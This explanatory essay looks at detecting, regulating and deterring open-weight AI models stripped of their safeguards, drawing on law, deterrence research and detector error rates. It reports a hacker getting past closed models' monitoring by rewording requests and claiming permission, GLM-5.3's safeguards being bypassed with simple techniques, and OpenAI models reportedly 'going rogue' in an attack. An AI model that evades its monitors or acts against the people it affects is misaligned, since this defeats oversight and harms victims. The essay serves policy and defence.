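A rule could instead depend on what the modification did. Gomes suggests testing a model's safety again after someone modifies it. Requiring this would suit companies that adapt models for customers, since they can weaken safeguards by accident and regulators can find them. The EU's ban on AI nudifiers already applies without a computing threshold, because it concerns what a system does.

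Regulators can also use the evidence against the original developer, or at least in discussions with it. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and so emphasises safeguards and documentation before release. If stripped versions of a company's last model appeared within days, that is relevant to its risk assessment for the next one. A regulator could use the evidence this way without tracing anyone who made a derivative.

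### What hubs and sellers owe under EU law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores files for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it knows. It must let people report such content but has no general duty to search for it. A report that a model is stripped therefore puts little legal pressure on a hub unless the model is also illegal. Most stripped language models probably aren't, so the hub is left to apply its own rules.

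Gomes argues that businesses that sell access to a modified model can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. Comparing the seller's version with the original model could help a court decide who was responsible, by showing that the original refused a dangerous request and the seller's version answered it.

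The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't apply to most hobbyists on Hugging Face. A company such as Venice.ai, which charges customers to use a stripped Mistral model, would find it harder to claim that exemption. But an injured person would still have to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, which could be difficult if a criminal had used the model's instructions to hurt them.

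### Where the file itself is unlawful

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal, but the models that offenders had tuned to make them were not. Offenders train these models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online, found an anonymous web page linking to models with the likenesses of 128 named victims.

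The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. As of August 25, the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force. DWF lists the provisions on a related offence, which covers tools that make fake intimate images, as already in force. The Home Office gave police guidance on those provisions in October in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

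The image-generator offence has several exceptions. Someone charged with possession can avoid conviction by proving that they received the model without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possession or supply can do so by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was. Other defences cover work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the media regulator Ofcom's online safety work.

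Authorised testing has a separate defence. The government can make regulations that allow chosen organisations to possess these models for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what the models can do. Without that permission, researchers could argue that they were helping to prevent crime, but they would have to prove it in court. That is a serious risk for a university or hub that wants to build a detector.

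The offence shouldn't affect developers of ordinary image generators, because it applies to things made or adapted for creating abuse images. The factsheet says the government is targeting offenders who optimise models for this purpose. An internet company that stores a user's file is also protected if it didn't know what the file was at upload and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out.

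What a hub does after a scan can affect whether it keeps this protection. A flag that could easily be wrong probably doesn't count as knowledge by itself, but as evidence accumulates, it becomes harder for the hub to argue that it didn't know. A hub that scans image models therefore needs a quick way to resolve flags. Leaving them unresolved for months could put it in a worse legal position than not scanning, although it would be perverse if that discouraged hubs from scanning.

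### Examining a model without making images

Police can test a suspected language model by asking it questions and keeping the answers. Doing the same with a model suspected of making child abuse images would create more of them, possibly of a real victim, and an examiner might have to look at the results. The test could also wrongly suggest that the model was harmless. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) points out that the prompts that produce the images may be obfuscated, so a plain request could return something innocent.

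The paper proposes a framework that combines several kinds of evidence. It examines the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words or images. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step, and a classifier can examine those steps, in principle without anyone completing a picture. The framework also inspects the weights directly and uses a neural network to encode the suspect model in a form that software can compare with others.

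This is still a proposal, and the researchers leave controlled experiments for future work. Those experiments will be difficult because a realistic test needs models that most people can't lawfully possess. Researchers could start with a lawful substitute, such as testing whether the method can tell which models someone had secretly trained on pictures of a particular building. Authorised organisations could then repeat the test on seized models under the new testing defence.

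The framework also tests for illegal training images, whereas the offence concerns the model's purpose. Finding such images would be strong evidence of an illegal purpose, but failing to find them wouldn't clear the model, since its maker might have adapted it another way.

A much simpler check would be enough for models the police have already seen. British border officers can scan a device for known abuse images in about 15 seconds by comparing its files with a national database. The new Act allows them to make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds such material. The police could in principle add fingerprints of known illegal models to the database. This would identify exact copies without running the models, but it would miss new or altered ones.

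### From a file to a conviction

A prosecutor also has to connect the file to a person. A hub may have only a username, an email address and some connection records, and the police may have to request these from a company in another country. Investigators may have little to start from, as with the anonymous page that the Internet Watch Foundation found. A seized computer is much better evidence because it may hold the model, the training images, a record of the training and messages about selling the model.

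Laws also differ across borders. The offence in England and Wales extends to British nationals and companies that act abroad, but a foreign uploader may be out of reach. The Scottish offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers models for making photographs and images that look like photographs, while the offence in England and Wales also covers some drawings and other non-photographic images.

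In October 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the constitution protects possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if they show no real person, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The ruling doesn't protect sharing the images, and it didn't address models. But an American charged with keeping a model at home could try to extend the argument, and American police may be less able to help with a British investigation if the conduct is lawful where the suspect lives.

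Weights alone also can't prove purpose. To convict someone of adapting a model, a prosecutor has to show that they adapted it to create abuse images. The training images, the model's name or an advertisement may show this. Possession is easier to prosecute, because once the prosecutor has shown what the file is, the accused has to prove that they didn't know. The Act's separate offence of helping child abuse through an internet service carries up to ten years in prison, but requires an intention to help. Someone whose account automatically converts thousands of models for other people probably wouldn't have that intention, even if one of the models turned out to be illegal.

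The amount of proof a court needs depends on the type of case. A company suing over a licence usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not, while a criminal court in England has to be sure of guilt. A detector's error rates show how much a flag should change the court's view:

odds after the flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Hurtado's scan caught 90% of stripped models in unseen families and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, so a flag makes the odds that a model was stripped about 8 times higher. The starting probabilities in this table come from the court's other evidence.

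| Probability that the model is stripped, before the scan | After a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 92% | 99% |

A flag could therefore decide a civil claim about whether a model is stripped if the other evidence already put the probability above about 11%. Criminal courts don't put a number on being sure, but if it meant 99%, the other evidence would already have to put the probability at 92%. The multiplier could be anywhere from about 4 to 30, given the range of plausible false positive rates for Hurtado's scan.

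Ancestry tests give much stronger results, with p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰⁸ for related models. A court shouldn't read such a p-value as the chance of a mistake, because someone could have mislabelled a file or compared the wrong copy, and both are vastly more likely than 10⁻³⁰⁸. The police would need careful records of where each file came from, and the defence should be able to repeat the test.

A court can decide whether a language model's refusals are gone without relying on a scan, because an expert can send the model harmful requests and show its answers. Testing a suspected abuse-image generator this way would mean making new abuse images, so the scan's error rate would matter much more. The proposed framework doesn't yet have an error rate that could be presented in court.

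## Does detection after release deter misuse, or only record it?

Detecting a stripped model after release mostly records what has already happened. The prospect of detection may deter some people who publish such models under a name they care about, but it is unlikely to deter someone who keeps a model on a private computer. Some models also answer harmful requests without any fine-tuning, so they have no fine-tuning signature to detect.

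### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a book about war, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces an opponent that an attack will probably fail, while punishment threatens to make the opponent suffer afterwards, even if the attack succeeds.

Self-degrading models and other built-in defences rely on denial, but attackers have mostly had good reason to expect to defeat them. Scanning uploaded files relies mainly on punishment, because the harmful model already exists by the time anyone scans it. A takedown does a little of both, since the uploader loses the page and other people have to look elsewhere for the model.

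The people who defend the target can also deny attackers success. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out how to attack the flaws these fixes repaired. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. Delivering each fix as soon as its code became public would remove this opportunity for every attacker, whichever model they used, without anyone having to detect the model.

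The chance of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review, which NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises for US policymakers. *Deterrence*, a later chapter by Nagin, describes some of the better studies. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, threatened much longer sentences for gun crimes and had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but offending hardly falls. California's threat of at least 25 years in prison for a third serious crime did reduce arrests among people with two earlier convictions, by about 20%. By contrast, the prospect of a short but nearly certain spell in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines.

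Durlauf and Nagin compare the certainty and severity of punishment while holding the expected sentence constant. A 5% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of one year both average six months, but the evidence suggests that the second deters more people. The UK's five-year maximum sentence for making an abuse-image model therefore probably matters less than the chance that the police find the model. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, though Nagin considers its effect ambiguous. These studies weren't about software, so the ranking may apply to it better than the effect sizes do.

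### The chance of a penalty

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is itself a product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. The same reasoning works for a harmful derivative:

P(penalty) = P(published) × P(scanned) × P(flagged) × P(acted on)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose someone publishes a stripped model on a hub that scans half of its uploads, catches 90% of the stripped models it scans, and penalises the uploader after a fifth of those flags. The chance of a penalty is

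1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

or 9%. For someone who never publishes, the first number is 0, so the whole product is 0. The 90% comes from Hurtado's test on unseen model families, and the other figures are invented. Scanning half of all uploads is generous, since Hugging Face's security scans look for malicious code and not for missing refusals.

| Improvement | Chance of a penalty, publisher | Chance of a penalty, private user |
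|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0% |
| The scan catches every stripped model | 10% | 0% |
| The hub scans every upload | 18% | 0% |
| The hub acts on every correct flag | 45% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

In this example, the hub acts on only 20% of correct flags. A perfect detector would raise a publisher's risk of a penalty by one percentage point, from 19% to 20%, while acting on every correct flag would multiply the risk by five. The hub can find many publishers from their models' names alone, and a better detector would not raise their risk above the 20% they already face. Research on better detectors therefore does little to deter misuse while hubs ignore most of what they could already find.

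Nagin also notes that the certainty of being caught deters only if it leads to something unpleasant, although the consequence needn't be severe. If the hub only deletes the file and the uploader needs an hour to put it back under another name, a 9% risk means losing about five minutes of work on average. Losing an account with thousands of followers is much worse, and some people may find a public accusation worse still. Nagin suggests that friends' disapproval and the loss of social standing can hurt offenders more than the official penalty.

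People respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog, quotes Nagin's finding that novices and people who don't offend think they are more likely to be caught than experienced offenders do. Escaping punishment also lowers a person's estimate of the risk. If each upload carried an independent 9% risk of a penalty, 39% of people who published ten stripped models would never have been penalized, and they might reasonably conclude that nobody was checking. A hub that wants to deter people would therefore do better to respond to a person's first stripped model than to wait until the tenth.

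### Who has something to lose?

The people who might make or use a stripped model differ in what others can detect and in what they could lose.

| Actor | What a scan could find | What the actor could lose | Likely deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who publishes models | The uploaded model | An account, followers, a reputation | Some |
| Company selling an unrestricted model | Little that its advertising doesn't reveal | Customers, payment services, money in court | Some, if a payment firm or the law objects |
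| Criminal using a model privately | Nothing | Nothing, unless police investigate the crime itself | Almost none |
| State | Nothing | Very little | Almost none |

Hobbyists are probably the easiest to deter, because they gain little from publishing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Someone who pays that and gives the result away gets mostly attention in return, which a ban could take away.

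A registered company has more to lose, but detection adds little to what people already know about the company. Venice.ai, for instance, openly sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards. The company could still respond to pressure from a payment processor, as Civitai did over models of real people.

Anonymous criminal sellers are harder to discourage. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that some services that spread malware returned within months after police disrupted them. Bumblebee disappeared in May 2024 and was back by October, SystemBC returned within three months, and DanaBot returned within six. The takedowns still forced customers to rebuild their attacks around other tools and made sellers more suspicious of buyers. Police action against people who sell stripped models to criminals might similarly make their business harder without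 stopping them for long.

A criminal who uses a model privately can still go to prison for a hack or a fraud, but that risk doesn't depend on whether anyone can detect harmful fine-tuning. Uren describes a young hacker who used AI to break into at least 14 companies. Investigators identified him because he had edited his CV on the hacked server he was using to launch his attacks.

His case is also discouraging for detection in general, because he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models whose developers could monitor him. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations in total. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to test the company's security. He wouldn't have faced even those flags if he had run a model on his own computer. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals with private models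 to direct teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in.

A state can pay for its own training runs, steal another country's model or adapt a public one, and has no reason to upload the result. Its agents rarely face arrest at home. Sanctions or retaliation might deter a state from a particular attack, but victims would need to show who carried it out, and they can seldom tell that from a model's weights.

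The people detection is most likely to deter are often not the ones who do the most harm. A scanning programme could considerably reduce the number of stripped models on a hub but barely affect criminals who make their own.

### Do publishers supply the less skilled?

Deterring a hobbyist could still prevent harm if other people would have misused the hobbyist's model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a related concern among security researchers about GLM-5.2, that cheap, capable open-weight models let less skilled people attempt attacks.

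Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to calculate who gains most from a release. Each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year, even if the developer withholds the model. If a group would get a benefit q from the model, the expected benefit that an immediate release adds by time t is

q × e^(−λt)

A group that finds substitutes quickly has a high λ, so the release adds little for it. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, after one year, the release adds 39% of the full benefit for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Opportunistic misusers have few other ways to get such a model, so their λ is close to 0 and they gain almost the full benefit.

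Commey's formula concerns the developer's decision, but it also applies to a hobbyist who uploads a stripped copy. A skilled criminal could have made that copy, so the upload saves them a little time, but it may give an unskilled criminal something they would never otherwise have had. The hacker in Uren's example gave the models vague instructions and let them do most of the technical work, which shows that unskilled criminals can do real damage.

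This is a good argument for deterring publishers, but it holds only if deterrence stops nearly all of them. More than 1,000 accounts on Hugging Face have published original stripped models. If deterrence had stopped nine in ten, about 100 would have remained, enough to supply every popular model family. Deterring a publisher makes a difference only if nobody else uploads an equivalent model.

Deterrence is more likely to work with large new models. Few hobbyists have the machines, skill and spare $1,200 to strip GLM-5.3, so discouraging a handful of them might delay the first public stripped copy. The delay would be useful if defenders spent it repairing software, but it would matter less if people could already get what they wanted from the original model.

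### When the original model already complies

GLM-5.3 seems to be a model of that kind. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

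According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 14%. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On a harder test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

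An attacker can bypass safeguards by changing the weights or only the prompt. Rewording a request leaves the file identical to the one Z.ai released, so neither a scan nor a comparison with the reference model would find a change. If the attacker changes the weights to remove the refusals, nobody else can see the signature unless the attacker publishes the modified model.

If rewording alone works 64% of the time, removing the refusals would raise the success rate to 100% and give the user about one and a half times as many answers. The gain is smaller for someone willing to ask again, because three independent tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A model may refuse some requests however often someone asks, but a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed probably saves users effort more than it gives them answers they couldn't otherwise get.

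Detection is more useful when the original model has strong safeguards, because a fine-tuned copy that complies with harmful requests then gives people a capability they didn't have, and stopping its spread keeps that capability from them. If the original's safeguards are weak, people could still get similar help from the official release even if every copy with its safeguards removed were taken down.

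### Has serious harm followed?

On October 6, 2026, six weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on his blog *Interconnects* that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. Cyberattacks would have increased, he thought, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. He challenged people who expected open-weight models to cripple important computer systems, saying that events would soon test their prediction.

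Then, in late October, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of a "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but he admitted to being "nervous" and accepted that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. In the Firefox experiment, for example, a real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the malicious page.

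AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports other results for GLM-5.3 from the same week. The security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. One success in several attempts doesn't make a model reliable, but an attacker can often retry.

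These tests support Anthropic's claim about capability, but they don't measure how often criminals use the model. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure that either, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws. Lambert thinks the rise in disclosures may partly reflect more people working to repair software, although he notes reports that emergency response teams were under strain.

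Lambert's prediction is harder to test than he suggests. When a criminal runs a model privately, victims see the attack but usually not the model behind it. Investigators knew which models Uren's hacker had used only because they obtained a copy of his files. Six weeks is also a short time for an attack to come to light, let alone for someone to trace it to a particular model. A small or moderate rise in attacks with GLM-5.3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

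Unseen attacks can't count as evidence that the warnings are correct, and a collapse of public infrastructure would be obvious whichever model had caused it. Lambert's observation is therefore evidence against the most alarming short-term predictions, but we can learn little from it about ordinary fraud, theft and extortion.

A hub could test more directly whether detection deters publishers. It could choose half of the major model families at random, announce that it would scan for stripped versions of those families and act on them, and compare uploads between the two halves over the next few months. Random choice matters because a hub may scan more when it already has more harmful uploads, which would make scanning look useless or even counterproductive. Nagin describes the same difficulty in early research on prisons, where crime rates and punishments influenced each other. The hub would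 also have to check whether publishers had moved to the other families or to other sites.

### What detection offers besides deterrence

Detection can be useful even if nobody fears a penalty. For example, it can be used to warn people who download a model without realising that its safeguards have been removed. A small company that wants a customer-service assistant might choose a popular derivative without noticing that it will help with almost any request. A warning could state how many harmful requests the model answered in a behavioural test, which the company could understand without knowing anything about weights.

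Detection can also measure how common stripped models are, including ones whose uploaders don't advertise them. Individual flags can be unreliable if researchers know the error rates:

share stripped = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a scan of randomly chosen uploads flagged 15%, Hurtado's detection rate of 90% and false positive rate of 11% would give an estimate that about 5% of uploads were stripped models. The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. At 3%, the bottom of Hurtado's range, it would be 14%. If the false positive rate were above 15%, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that false alarms alone could explain the flags. A much larger test on harmless models would make the estimate far more useful, and researchers could then repeat the scan each month to see whether stripped models were becoming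 more common.

Investigators who find a model on a seized computer can work out where it came from. A match with a popular public derivative narrows the search very little, because thousands of people may have downloaded it. A match between two copies of an unpublished derivative is more informative, since it suggests that one owner got it from the other or that both got it from the same source. Knowing how a criminal obtained a model can also show whether a takedown might have made a difference.

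Takedowns also slow casual access. This is a form of denial, because a person who gives up after a short search is put off by the inconvenience, not by fear of punishment.

The evidence may be most useful to developers deciding what to release next. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights, it planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls, and gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out 11 days after that report. A month later, Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to bypass, so the delay doesn't seem to have produced strong ones.

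A delay can also give defenders a head start. In Commey's model, the delay succeeds only if defenders put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Commey assumes that the time defenders need follows an exponential distribution, in which many finish early and a few take very long. If they needed a month on average, about 30% would finish within 11 days. Records of earlier derivatives could help a developer choose a more realistic period. The developer could also test a stripped copy of the new model before release to see what people will soon be able to do with it.

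### What wrongful flags cost

A flag can be wrong because the model still refuses harmful requests. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the person who modified the model meant harm, because a security researcher may have removed the refusals for legitimate work. Uren argues that nobody can tell lawful security testing from criminal hacking without knowing the context, and a file of weights contains very little of that context.

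Detector tests count a flag as a mistake only if the model wasn't stripped, not if the person who stripped it was doing legitimate work. When 5% of uploaded models are stripped, about 30% of the models flagged by Hurtado's scan have in fact been stripped. If a third of the stripped models came from people doing legitimate work, only about 20% of the flags would point to someone who might deserve a penalty. The one-third figure is a guess.

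Penalties for harmless uploads add up quickly for people who publish a lot. With the same scanning and enforcement as before, the chance of a penalty for each harmless model is

1 × 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.011

or about 1%. A hobbyist with one model could ignore that risk. An account that converts 1,000 harmless models would expect 11 penalties, provided its models triggered false alarms as often as those in Hurtado's test. If three penalties led to a ban, the hub would almost certainly ban it.

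Wrongful penalties also discourage honest users. If Nagin's finding about non-offenders applies here, these users will overestimate the risk of a penalty more than experienced offenders do. A university group might stop publishing modified models after hearing about one unfair ban, while someone who has already opened several anonymous accounts would open another. Commey recommends measuring how much a safeguard deters misuse separately from how much it hinders legitimate work, and hubs could do the same for their scans.

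Defenders could lose a lot if hubs suspend flagged models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers can get. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI models. The GLM-5.2 model that helped contain the attack was an official release, which a hub wouldn't normally flag. But a security team that had adapted the model to analyse malicious code might find its version suspended during an incident, when waiting several days for an appeal would be very damaging.

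A hub can reduce this risk by keeping a flagged model available while a person reviews it, unless other evidence suggests an immediate danger. It could also let security teams register their modified models in advance. Registration would help established companies more than independent researchers, and some teams would hesitate to tell a public site what they were working on. Their safest choice might be to keep the model private, where no hub would scan it.
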